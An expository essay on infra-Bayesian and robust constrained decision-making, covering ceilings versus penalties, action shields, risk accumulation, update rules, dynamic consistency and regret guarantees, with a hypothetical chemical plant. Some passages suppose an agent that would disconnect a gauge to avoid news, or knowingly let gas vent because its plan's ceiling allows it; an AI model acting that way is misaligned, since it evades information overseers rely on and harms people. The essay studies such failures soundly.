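### Folding a ceiling back into the objective

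Engineers have studied worst-case choice with ceilings outside infra-Bayesianism, under the name "robust constrained Markov decision processes". *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) defines such a process as having finitely many states and actions and a set of possible transition rules. The agent minimizes the worst-case total of one cost while keeping the worst-case totals of some other costs below fixed ceilings. It works out each worst case separately, as in the flood example.

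A single law in Matolcsi's form, with ceilings added, is a process of this kind. Researchers call its uncertainty rectangular, meaning that Murphy may choose separately for each state and action. But these processes have no prior over rival hypotheses, and their ceilings usually limit a discounted total rather than the probability that something ever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, venting for certain at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a ceiling of 0.01 would allow it.

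Ceilings are awkward to compute with, so one alternative is to replace each ceiling with a penalty weight on the quantity it limits. When the environment is fully known, and under mild conditions, some choice of weights makes the best achievable total, penalties included, equal to the best result under the original ceilings. Mathematicians call this strong duality. The weights multiply worst cases that the agent has already computed separately, so this method, unlike the simple penalty K, isn't subject to masking, although it can still fail.

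*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, which can be pictured as a machine that is either running or in maintenance. While the machine is running, the agent can leave it alone or request maintenance. A request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and maintenance lasts one step. The agent has to maximize running time while guaranteeing a minimum amount of maintenance. The worst case for running time is a success probability of 0.75, and the worst case for maintenance is 0.25.

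With a discount factor of 0.5, running time adds up to at most 2. An agent that always requests maintenance guarantees 0.222 units of maintenance and 1.455 units of running time. An agent that never requests it guarantees no maintenance and 2 units of running time. Suppose the agent must guarantee 0.111 units of maintenance, half the maximum. Among policies that request maintenance with the same probability at every running step, the best one requests it about 47% of the time and guarantees 1.70 units of running time. No fixed weight on maintenance, measured in units of running time, leads the agent to this policy. Each further unit of guaranteed maintenance takes away less running time than the one before, so if requesting maintenance sometimes is better than never requesting it, always requesting it is better still. The agent therefore never requests maintenance when the weight is below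 about 2.45, and always does when it is above. Calculating with weights also gives 1.73 units of running time, which no policy with a constant request probability can guarantee while meeting the requirement.

How much this matters for an infra-Bayesian agent is less clear. Its policies can depend on the whole history, so it could toss a coin at the start and then either always or never request maintenance. On average, this guarantees both the required 0.111 and the predicted 1.73, provided Murphy must commit to a success rate before the toss. Ma and colleagues mention a proof that strong duality holds for a different space of policies. So the gap may close, but half the time the machine would get no maintenance at all, which is not usually what people who write a safety requirement have in mind.

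Even when a correct penalty weight exists, the agent may not find the policy that goes with it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the policy in whichever direction lowers the total fastest. Kitamura and colleagues showed that this can get stuck in an example with two possible environments. Switching from one action to the other lowers the main cost in the environment where that cost is highest, but raises the constrained cost in the environment where the constrained cost is highest. The two effects cancel out, so the search stops at a policy that is clearly not the best.

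Their alternative, the epigraph form, sets a target for the main cost and finds the policy whose largest overshoot, over the target or over any ceiling, is as small as possible. It then lowers the target if nothing overshoots and raises it otherwise. In the three-policy example with a ceiling of 0.05, every policy overshoots something at a target of 1, but the quick-checks policy overshoots nothing at a target of 2, so the answer is 2. The search always works on the requirement furthest from being met, so it never adds up effects that might cancel.

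The 2024 paper claimed that this was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for such problems. The claim was wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum that retracts its main result. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, found that gradient descent can get stuck even without ceilings. In their example with two possible environments, the search can stay near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 when another policy achieves 0.1. The epigraph form still restates the problem correctly, but the proof that a quick search solves it no longer holds.

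The 2026 paper also shows that finding a nearly optimal policy under several ceilings is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty is rectangular, and so is deciding whether any policy satisfies the ceilings. A search algorithm that solved every case of either problem quickly could also be used to solve a large class of famous problems that most computer scientists think have no quick solution.

Computational difficulty counts against ceilings and in favour of penalties. With one rectangular law and one loss, an agent can find the best policy efficiently by dynamic programming, working out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. It can use the same method to find out whether any policy meets a single ceiling under a single law. Separate ceilings for many laws are harder. Kitamura and colleagues show that it is computationally hard to find a policy that does nearly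 as well as possible across a finite list of exactly known environments, judged by the worst of them. An agent that could always find a policy meeting a given ceiling in every environment on the list could solve that problem too, by trying different ceilings. So the repair for averaging is hard to compute even when each law leaves nothing uncertain. These results are about the hardest cases, and for agents whose actions depend only on the current state, so a particular plant may be much easier.

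Ma and colleagues offer an algorithm that doesn't use penalty weights. It improves whichever constraint the current policy violates, and works on the main objective when there is no violation. They tested it on a grid of 24 squares with a short route past hazards and a longer, safer one. In training every move went as intended, but in the test the agent sometimes slipped. Their algorithm learned the longer route, while a version that did not account for the uncertainty learned the short one. However, their guarantee allows the final policy to exceed its ceilings by an amount that grows with the width of the uncertainty set. They added this dependence after a discussion during peer review exposed an error. Designers who want a ceiling because they know little about the plant will have a wide set, so the guarantee is weak for them.

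### Removing actions

The plant's designers could also remove "skip" from the list of actions. No law, prior weight or price can then bring it back. Masking and averaging have no effect either, because the agent never calculates the gain from skipping. Unlike a penalty or a ceiling, the removal holds even when all the agent's laws are false, provided it is enforced outside the agent's reasoning.

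But the guarantee covers only what the agent does, not whether gas escapes. Under the law given earlier, checking always keeps the plant sealed, so if the agent can only check, the upper probability of an escape is zero. If real checks sometimes fail, gas will escape over the town even though the agent has done nothing forbidden.

Also, few actions are dangerous in every situation. Opening a valve may be routine at low pressure and disastrous at high pressure. The designers therefore have to remove actions state by state, for instance by removing action a in state s whenever T(s, a) allows an immediate violation with a probability above some limit. This is again a ceiling on the probability of a violation, applied to one step at a time, and it is only as reliable as the model behind T.

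The filter also has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose that after three hours without cooling, every action available to the agent might vent gas. A filter that checks only for immediate danger lets the agent leave the cooling off for three hours, and then has no action left to permit. The filter has to work backwards, removing actions that could lead to a state with no safe actions, then actions that could lead to a state where every action has now been removed, and so on. If this process removes every action in the starting state, the designers again have no permitted policy.

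Ma and colleagues list several such methods from the safe reinforcement learning literature. Shields, which engineers derive from a formal specification, restrict what the agent can do while it runs. Other systems correct unsafe commands in real time, or limit the agent's exploration to states from which it can recover. A shield could sit between an infra-Bayesian agent and the plant without any change to the agent's reasoning. The agent should know about the shield, though, because otherwise its laws will describe what happens after actions that never reach the plant.

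### Many small risks

Both ceilings and filters permit a little risk, and moral philosophers have argued about whether a prohibition can. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for theories that forbid certain acts outright. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) retells their main example, in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If he means to kill them, shooting him may be legitimate defence. If he doesn't, shooting him kills an innocent man, which the theory prohibits.

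One possible answer is a threshold, so that the prohibition applies only if it is sufficiently certain that the act is of the forbidden kind. Smith and Jackson object that such permissions don't combine. Each of two acts can be on the permitted side of the threshold while doing both is not. With more acts the effect becomes dramatic. If each of 100 acts has an independent 0.01 chance of breaking the prohibition, the chance that at least one of them does is

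1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that checks each act against a limit of 0.01 will approve all 100 of them.

For a worst-case agent, limiting the chance of a violation to 0.01 at each of 100 acts may not limit the chance of at least one violation overall. If the limit holds at each act given everything that has happened so far, Murphy can raise the overall chance to at most about 0.63. But if the limit applies only to each act considered by itself, Murphy can arrange for exactly one of the 100 acts to be a violation, with each equally likely to be the one, so the upper probability of a violation is 1.

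The objection is serious for filters that judge one step at a time. It is weaker against a ceiling on U(π, Λ), because V there is the event that a violation ever happens and the agent checks whole policies. Under a ceiling of 0.1 and the step-by-step law, a policy may include 10 acts with a 0.01 risk each, for a total risk of 0.096, but not 11. A penalty for each violation also avoids the problem, since 100 such acts carry an expected penalty of K, but it allows the agent to decide that the acts are worth that penalty.

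Checking whole policies only partly answers the objection, because someone has to decide where a policy begins and ends. If a hundred agents each perform one of the acts, they all stay within their ceilings, but the town faces the same 63% risk. Risk can also build up this way when a single agent acts over time. Suppose it has performed ten of the acts without a violation and now recalculates its upper probability, counting only future risk. The risk it has already taken no longer counts, so it has room for ten more acts.

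## Whether a prohibition survives new evidence

The agent that allows itself ten more acts after surviving the first ten has abandoned its plan. It approved only ten at the start because eleven would have exceeded its ceiling, and it knew then that all ten might go well. Whether an agent keeps to such a plan depends on its update rule, the way it revises its beliefs after an observation. A Bayesian that minimizes expected loss under a single distribution and updates by Bayes' rule will never want to depart from its plan. The obvious extension of Bayes' rule to a set of distributions doesn't guarantee this.

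### Updating every member separately

Suppose somebody draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, no harm follows. Otherwise, the agent must choose between action A, which does harm if the ball is black, and action B, which does harm if it is red. The designers have capped the upper probability of harm at 0.4.

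Before hearing anything, the agent compares two plans for the case where the ball isn't yellow. Choosing B does harm exactly when the ball is red, so its risk is 1/3 under every distribution in the set. Choosing A does harm when the ball is black, so its risk is λ, which can be as high as 2/3. Only B meets the ceiling, so the agent plans to choose B.

The agent then learns "not yellow". In separate updating, it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keeps all the results. A distribution that assigns black probability λ assigns "not yellow" probability 1/3 + λ, so the agent divides that distribution's probabilities for the remaining colors by 1/3 + λ.

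| | Risk in advance | Worst case | Risk after "not yellow" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | λ | 2/3 | λ / (1/3 + λ) | 2/3, at λ = 2/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | (1/3) / (1/3 + λ) | 1, at λ = 0 |

Neither action now meets the ceiling. If the agent then chooses the action with the lower worst-case risk, it switches to A. But at the start, the agent rejected the plan of choosing A whenever the ball isn't yellow, because that plan's risk of up to 2/3 exceeded its ceiling.

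The mistake is dividing by the probability of the evidence. B looks terrible after the news because the urn might hold no black balls, in which case a ball that isn't yellow must be red. But then 60 of the 90 balls would be yellow, so the agent would have heard "not yellow" only a third of the time. Dividing by 1/3 triples the risk, and the agent then takes this possibility as seriously as the one in which there are no yellow balls and the news was certain. In general, after the division, a distribution that gave the evidence a 1% chance counts as much as one that gave it a 50% chance.

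An agent that foresees its switch also has a reason to avoid the news. If it commits to B first, the risk is 1/3, but if it learns the news, it will choose A and the risk may be 2/3. At the chemical plant, such an agent might prefer to disconnect a gauge rather than read it.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel's update rule omits the Bayesian step of dividing by the probability of the observation. The agent removes the outcomes the observation rules out and keeps the other probabilities unchanged. In the urn example, each distribution becomes a contribution that gives red 1/3 and black λ. The missing 2/3 − λ is the probability the distribution gave to yellow.

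The agent also attaches a number b to each contribution m, namely the expected loss that its plan would have incurred in the branches that didn't happen. It scores an action by

L = the maximum, over all pairs (m, b), of m(ℓ) + b

where m(ℓ) is the loss of each remaining outcome multiplied by its weight in m and added up. If harm counts as a loss of 1, then b is 0 here, because a yellow ball does no harm. A scores λ at worst, which is 2/3, and B scores 1/3. These are the figures the agent had in advance, so it keeps to B.

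The purpose of b becomes clear if yellow balls also do harm, whatever the agent chooses. Then b is 2/3 − λ. A scores λ + 2/3 − λ, which is always 2/3, while B scores 1/3 + 2/3 − λ, which can reach 1. A is now the better action, both in advance and after the news. Separate updating considers only the balls that aren't yellow, so it can't distinguish the two versions and recommends A in both. An agent that updated without the division or b would choose B in both.

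The two versions have the same structure as Ellsberg's two pairs of bets, which Hill (2020) turns into an investor's choice with $10 million at stake. Anyone who shares the usual preferences between those bets must still take the yellow balls into account after learning that the ball drawn isn't yellow.

The last step is to rescale. Let L₀ be the score if everything went perfectly from now on (a loss of 0 in every remaining outcome), and L₁ the score if everything went as badly as possible (a loss of 1). Then

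updated loss = (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

When yellow is harmless, L₀ is 0 and L₁ is 1, so the scores don't change. When yellow does harm, L₀ is 2/3 and L₁ is 1, so A's score falls from 2/3 to 0 and B's stays at 1. An updated loss of 0 means only that A makes the worst case no worse than it already was, and A still does harm if the ball is black. An agent that compared its ceiling of 0.4 with the rescaled score would approve A, although A's risk is 2/3. A ceiling therefore has to apply to the score before rescaling.

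Rescaling becomes useful when the agent holds several laws. The difference L₁ − L₀ measures how much is still at stake under a law, and the agent multiplies the law's prior weight by it, much as a Bayesian multiplies by the probability of the evidence. In the earlier example, the plant's agent gave the sound-valve law a weight of 0.95 and the worn-valve law 0.05, so it skipped the check. Suppose it now sees the pressure wobble, which has a chance of exactly 0.02 under the first law and 0.5 under the second, and Murphy then chooses afresh. L₁ − L₀ equals the chance of the wobble under each law, so the new weights are in the ratio 0.019 to 0.025, or about 0.43 to 0.57. Skipping the check now scores about 0.058 and checking still scores 0.01, so the agent checks. In this case the evidence rightly strengthens the prohibition.

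A law under which nothing the agent does can matter any more has L₁ equal to L₀, so its weight drops to zero.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with an earlier rule equivalent to this one, stated in terms of orderings of policies. Infra-Bayesianism added the description in terms of convex sets of pairs (m, b).

### What dynamic consistency guarantees

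An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever one continuation of its plan looks better than another after an observation, it also looked better in advance. For the infra-Bayesian update this follows from rearranging the formula for the updated loss:

loss of the whole plan = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) × updated loss

L₀ and L₁ are the same for every continuation, so the continuation with the lowest updated loss also gives the whole plan the lowest loss.

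The result requires a loss function that stays the same over time and lies within fixed limits, here 0 and 1. The set of pairs must be closed and convex, and small changes in the losses must change the worst case only slightly. Any ordinary credal set, such as the urn's, satisfies this. It must be possible to tell from a finite history whether the observation has occurred. Kosoy and Appel also cover vaguer evidence, provided its likelihood varies continuously with the outcome. Finally, L₁ must be greater than L₀, since otherwise there is nothing left to decide.

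The two plans must also agree on what to do in every other branch, and b must correctly record what the agent would have lost there. If the agent misremembers its plan for the yellow ball, it may choose the wrong action after "not yellow". This basic version of the result also assumes that what the agent does after one observation can't affect what happens after another, which may be false if somebody predicts the agent's behavior.

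With this rule, the agent that has survived ten risky acts finds no room for more. Its ceiling is 0.1 and each act carries a risk of up to 0.01. After ten safe acts, the worst-case contribution has a total weight of 0.904, and b is 0.096, the probability that something would have gone wrong by now. An eleventh act would bring the total to

0.096 + 0.904 × 0.01 ≈ 0.105

so the agent stops. Surviving a risk doesn't give it permission to run the same risk again.

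### Binding the plan or binding the moment

The agent achieves this by counting branches that it knows are unreal, which can lead it to choose a harmful action. In the urn example, it still chooses B after hearing "not yellow". If the urn holds no black balls, the ball must be red and B is certain to do harm. The agent accepts this because most draws from such an urn would have produced a yellow ball and harmed nobody, even though it knows that this ball isn't yellow.

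The effect can be much worse than this, even without Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an alarm at the plant sounds in exactly 1% of runs. Once it sounds, gas will escape over the town unless the agent shuts the plant down, which costs $10,000. The ceiling on the probability of venting is 0.05. Ignoring the alarm vents gas in 1% of runs, which is within the ceiling, and saves an average of $100 a run, so the agent plans to ignore it. When the alarm sounds, a dynamically consistent agent follows this plan, knowing that gas will escape over the town.

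A penalty for the damage from venting would have prevented this. If the designers had set it at $400,000, the agent would have compared that figure with $10,000 when the alarm sounded. It would have reached the same answer in advance, because multiplying both figures by 0.01 doesn't change which is larger. A ceiling on the whole plan, by contrast, permits some violations, and the agent will commit them wherever they save the most money.

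A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's posts asked, roughly, why an agent should defer to a plan it made when it knew less. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same of Bayes' rule. Nothing forces an agent to relate its present beliefs to its earlier ones, but an agent that can bind its successors will want them to act well by its own standards. Kosoy allowed an exception when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own.

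Before the agent starts, the designers calculate the upper probability that it will violate the prohibition. That figure holds only for the policy they examined, so they lose the guarantee if the agent abandons that policy partway through. Still, most people who forbid an agent to gas a town would not be satisfied with a low average rate of violations across runs. They also mean that the agent must not gas the town today, given what it knows today.

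The designers could add a separate requirement that the ceiling hold after every history without a violation, using the separately updated set. An agent with this requirement would shut the plant down when the alarm sounded. It would also have to check the ceiling from the start of the plan, or it would again conclude that the ceiling allowed ten more acts.

The urn example shows that this stricter requirement can be impossible to meet. After "not yellow", the upper probability of harm is 2/3 for A and 1 for B. Choosing between them with a fair coin causes harm with probability exactly 1/2, whatever λ is, and no other mixture has a lower worst case. So no policy meets a ceiling of 0.4 after this observation, even though some policy meets it in advance.

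Loosening the ceiling to 0.7 allows A, which has a risk of up to 2/3, but still excludes B, which has a risk of 1/3. The rule was meant to make the agent more careful at each moment, but it doubles the risk the agent may take overall.

One compromise is to impose the ceiling on the whole plan and also at each later moment when some action can meet it. This gives the right answer for the alarm and allows B under a ceiling of 0.4, but it still excludes B under a ceiling of 0.7. The designers would have to decide case by case whether they care more about how often violations happen or about what the agent knows when it acts.

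### Rectangular sets

Economists have tried to avoid the conflict by restricting which sets an agent may hold. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, took dynamic consistency as a central axiom and found that it leads to separate updating with rectangular sets. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probability for an observation with any other member's probabilities for what follows always gives a member of the set. Murphy then gains nothing from choosing again after the observation, because he could already choose separately for each branch.

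The urn's set isn't rectangular, because Murphy can't choose the probability of "not yellow" separately from the probability of black given "not yellow". For example, the distribution that makes red certain after "not yellow" also gives "not yellow" its lowest probability. To make the set rectangular, the designers would have to add every combination of a probability from 1/3 to 1 for "not yellow" with a probability from 0 to 2/3 for black given "not yellow". The enlarged set is called the rectangular hull.

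In the hull, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. B now has a worst case of 1 and A has a worst case of 2/3, both before and after the news. The agent is consistent, since it prefers A from the start, but it achieves this by ignoring the number of red balls, which was the only thing it knew for certain. No plan now meets the ceiling of 0.4, even though B actually does harm only a third of the time.

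*Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* treats this problem in general. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's set of distributions to be rectangular, but the set allowed by its information may not be. The agent may therefore adopt distributions that its information rules out, though under some further axioms all of them lie in the rectangular hull of the allowed set.

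Other economists keep the original set and let the update depend on the plan. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the agent's preferences, the observation and the available options. In the urn, if A and B are the only options, discarding every distribution with fewer than 15 black balls is enough to stop the agent from switching to A. If yellow balls did harm too, the agent would need to keep some of those distributions, because A would then be the right choice. The selection therefore carries information about the yellow branch, as b does in the infra-Bayesian rule.

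A later paper, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, explains that Epstein and Schneider needed their restriction because they used a stronger notion of dynamic consistency. If they had required it for every possible observation, their theory would have reduced to ordinary expected utility. The difficulty also arises outside worst-case reasoning. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) studied a different way of choosing under Knightian uncertainty. They asked when an agent can be dynamically consistent while ignoring branches that didn't happen, and arrived at a condition much like rectangularity.

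Hill thinks the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formalization removes the conflict. Even if he is right about what rationality requires, a policy of choosing A after "not yellow" still carries a risk of up to 2/3, so designers who cap the risk at 0.4 need an agent that doesn't follow that policy.

Rectangularity does no harm when the world works that way. In the plant law with the states "sealed" and "vented", Murphy chooses the chance of venting afresh at each step. If the agent can see which state the plant is in, it can update each distribution separately and still keep to its plan. Problems arise when a hidden fact that stays fixed, such as the condition of a valve, affects both what the agent observes and what happens next. Even then, rectangularity would only make the agent's preferences consistent over time. It would not fix the ignored alarm,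 because that example involves a single distribution, and a set with one member is always rectangular.

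## What the agent is guaranteed when its models leave out the true environment

A consistent update rule keeps the agent to the plan it originally made with its own models. If those models leave out the true environment, the plan may be bad, and the agent will still follow it.

How much harm it does to leave out the true environment depends on how the models are wrong. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that watches coin tosses and assumes they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. After seeing h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) on the next one. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is the best that any model of a biased coin can do. But if the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the agent ends each run giving a probability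 of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, when the next run will be all the other side. It takes longer to correct itself every time and never reaches a good approximation.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a law that leaves such a coin open. In return it gets an upper limit on its long-run loss.

### Regret and learnability

**Regret** measures how much worse a policy does under a law than the best policy for that law, with both judged by the worst case:

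Reg(π, Λ) = L(π, Λ) − L*(Λ)

L*(Λ) is the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under Λ. The agent is compared with one that knows the law from the start but doesn't know what Murphy will do within it.

A class of laws is learnable if there is a policy for each discount factor γ such that the regret under every law in the class approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent's effective life gets longer, so it has more rounds in which to learn. It may do badly for thousands of rounds as long as their share of its effective life approaches 0.

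Some classes aren't learnable. In the example of heaven and hell, the agent's first action irreversibly determines which one it ends up in, so no policy has low regret in both environments. Knightian uncertainty doesn't help with traps like this one, because a single environment is a special case of a law.

Now suppose that the true environment obeys some law Λ in a learnable class. That is, after every history, its probabilities for what comes next are among those that Λ allows. Murphy could then have picked this very environment, so

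expected loss of π in the true environment ≤ L(π, Λ) = L*(Λ) + Reg(π, Λ)

and the last term vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the best worst-case policy for Λ, even though it never had a model of the environment itself. If the environment obeys several laws, the inequality holds for all of them, and the law with the lowest L* gives the tightest limit. As Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out, this means that a low-regret agent also takes advantage of environments that aren't hostile, to the extent that one of its true laws describes what is good about them.

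The agent described earlier, which minimizes an average over laws, gets the same guarantee. Its average regret is at least w times its regret under a law of weight w, so under a law with a weight of 0.001 the regret is at most 1,000 times the average. When the class is learnable and every law has nonzero weight, the average regret goes to 0, so the regret under each law does too, although a low weight delays this.

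### Learning without finding out which law is true

The simplest laws are infra-bandits, which assign each action a credal set of observations that stays the same in every round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of infra-bandits is learnable, using the bandit argument given earlier. By the law of large numbers, the best action's average loss ends up no higher than its worst case, and the agent prefers another action only while that action does at least as well. The agent explores in the remaining rounds, whose share of the total shrinks toward zero.

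The agent never needs to identify the true law, because its policy of favouring the action with the best record is defined without reference to any law.

Kosoy proved a more general theorem for laws with states, like the plant's. Any class of such laws is learnable if each law has finitely many states and is communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. The theorem applies to the plant law, whose states are "sealed" and "vented", only if the agent can always bring the plant back to "sealed", so it doesn't apply if venting is permanent.

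### Patterns that no hypothesis contains

Matolcsi shows that an ordinary learner that does well on a broad class of environments may not do reasonably well outside it. In his first example, the agent chooses between a good action with a loss of 0 and a bad action with a loss of 1, and observes a 0 or a 1 in each round. All its hypotheses are ordinary bandits. One possible policy is to play the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the good action as soon as the pattern breaks.

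Under any ordinary bandit, the observations soon stop alternating between 0 and 1. The agent plays the bad action twice on average if 0 and 1 are equally likely, and at most 2.2 times on average for any other odds. The policy's regret therefore goes to 0 for every hypothesis, so it counts as having learned the class. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever. Some noise wouldn't prevent this kind of failure, because a looser version of the policy could tolerate occasional breaks in the pattern. If the bad action is venting gas and the observations come from a gauge, a learner proven to have low regret could vent gas in every round because the gauge readings alternate.

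Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can misbehave on a sequence that the larger set still leaves out. A hypothesis with a few hidden states can produce the alternating sequence, but no hypothesis with finitely many states can produce the sequence with a 1 in every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 6 is square-free and 12 is not.) Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce an agent with this particular flaw. But the theory is meant to rule out such flaws by proof, and low regret on the hypotheses doesn't do that.

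A Bayesian agent that follows the best possible policy for its prior does better when it knows that its actions can't affect what it observes and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. It then never takes an action that is worse than some other action whatever happens. This result no longer holds once the agent allows that its actions may affect later observations.

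Infra-bandits alone don't fix the agent's flaw. Suppose that each observed 1 adds a loss of 2 and each 0 adds nothing, on top of the loss from the action. The only infra-bandit law that the alternating world obeys allows any observations. Murphy can then show a 1 in every round, so L* is 2 per round. The fooled agent also loses an average of 2 per round, 1 from the observations and 1 from the bad action. It therefore has no regret, although avoiding the bad action would have halved its loss.

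A law that fixes every odd-numbered observation at 0 lowers L* to 1, so the fooled agent now has a regret of 1 per round. An agent that holds this law and has low regret therefore can't have the flaw.

The law need not describe the whole pattern. For example, Matolcsi's law for the square-free sequence puts a 0 in every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. About 0.67 of all positions are open (3/4 × 8/9), while about 0.61 are square-free (6/π²).

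| Per round | Observations | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy shows a 1 wherever the law allows, agent plays the good action | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Square-free sequence, agent is fooled | 1.22 | 1 | 2.22 |
| Square-free sequence, agent plays the good action | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

Under this law, L* is 1.33. If the agent were fooled by the square-free sequence, Murphy would produce that sequence and raise the loss to 2.22, so a low-regret agent can't be fooled by it.

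It may still slip now and then. The guarantee limits the total to 1.33 per round and the observations account for 1.22, which leaves room for the bad action in up to 12% of rounds. If another law also puts a 0 in every position divisible by 25, L* falls to 1.28 and the figure drops to about 6%. In general, when the agent's actions don't affect its other losses, the guarantee implies that

share of rounds with the bad action ≤ (L* − a) / k

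where a is the average loss from everything else and k is the extra loss from the bad action. The agent's record on the bad action is thus only as good as its laws about everything else.

Matolcsi thinks the theory's main hope is a class of laws that is small enough for an agent to handle but comes close enough to every environment the agent can expect to meet. He considers this promising and an improvement on ordinary learning theory, but doubts that anyone can turn "can expect to meet" into a useful theorem.

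### False promises in Morse code

In another of Matolcsi's examples, false messages fool both kinds of agent. The bad action again brings a larger loss than the good one, some observations are more pleasant than others, and the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. The agent doesn't know this last fact, so it experiments and finds no connection. Then it notices that the observations so far spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions haven't mattered until now, but that if it plays the bad action until a certain round, a long run of pleasant observations will follow. The agent complies, but no reward comes. A new message then apologizes for the lie and promises a reward for playing the bad action a while longer.

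A Bayesian agent with a strange enough prior will fall for these false promises again and again. The prior has to give a fair weight to each hypothesis in which a Morse message appears and the promised reward follows, and almost no weight to anything else that would produce Morse code. Each new message then makes the agent nearly certain of the matching hypothesis. Discounting eventually makes the rewards too remote to be worth waiting for, but by then the agent has wasted a substantial part of its effective life. There is no trap, because every promised effect is temporary. The hypothesis class is learnable, but it leaves out the true environment, in which the promises are false.

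An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake if its prior favours laws that force Murphy to announce rewards in Morse code and then deliver them. If Murphy were free to choose the observations, he would be unlikely to produce Morse code, since he could make them all unpleasant instead. So the agent concludes that one of these laws must be forcing him, and it complies with the messages. The guarantee still holds, because the laws that the world does obey allow much worse observations than the agent is getting. The agent can therefore lose some utility by complying and still get at least the guaranteed amount.

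A more natural prior might protect both agents. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, a world that rewards doing what the message asks isn't much more likely than one that rewards the opposite. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a closely related problem, a sequence whose even bits are all the same while its odd bits can follow any pattern. A suitable form of Solomonoff induction comes to predict the even bits with near certainty, and no message hidden in the odd bits can keep misleading it.

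This weakens one of the original arguments for infra-Bayesianism, because Kosoy and Appel used almost the same sequence to show why an agent needs laws. An ideal Bayesian predictor learns the pattern even though each of its hypotheses describes the world completely. But Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, and the theorem covers only prediction. Matolcsi didn't know whether an agent that acts on such a prior would also resist promises of distant rewards. He also listed prediction as an open problem when the even bits are only biased towards one value.

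### The hot stove again

The same slack in the guarantee explains why an agent that knows a hot stove burns may touch it after a run of unexplained good luck. As before, let a burn add a loss of 2, and let everything else in the agent's life add a loss between 0 and 3 per round. The agent's only law is that the stove always burns. If the agent doesn't touch the stove, the worst Murphy can do is set the other loss to 3, so L* is 3. The formula then gives the following limits.

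| Average loss from everything else | Share of rounds in which the guarantee allows a touch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 or less | 100% |

In every row, the agent is certain that touching the stove will burn it. But it avoided the stove only to keep its total loss at or below 3. When luck alone brings the total down to 1, the agent can burn itself in every round and still stay within that limit.

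The guarantee allows this behaviour but doesn't require it, and in the comments under Matolcsi's post, Kosoy disputed that a sensible agent would behave this way. She first suggested that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, much as early chemists must have looked foolish to onlookers while doing experiments that led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that the agent in his story has finished exploring. It has burned its hand many times, and a change in the weather then removes the guarantee that it will stay away from the stove.

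Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't rule this out, but thought that natural learning algorithms would. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the best policy for it, so it touches the stove only if touching it is beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. This assumes that the best policy is a reasonable one, but under the stove law, a policy that touches the stove after enough good luck has the same worst case as one that never does, so both count as best.

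To separate them, she proposed a stricter standard called robust optimality. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are best for the law with a little noise added. With noise, good luck sometimes occurs whatever Murphy chooses. A policy that touches the stove at those times does worse in the worst case, so only the policy that never touches it remains best. An agent that converged to the robustly optimal policy for the true law would avoid the stove.

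Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal, because an environment can obey two laws with different robustly optimal policies. In her example, observation p adds a loss of 0 and q a loss of 1, while action a adds 0 and b adds 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy. But the environment may also obey a stricter law under which b makes p more likely, and under some such laws, playing b after seeing p is robustly optimal. An agent can't converge to both policies. She considered adding the assumption that actions don't affect observations, which would make "always a" right in every case. But making this consistent seemed to require coin tosses that Murphy can't foresee, and she thought these would interfere with the theory's treatment of environments that predict the agent.

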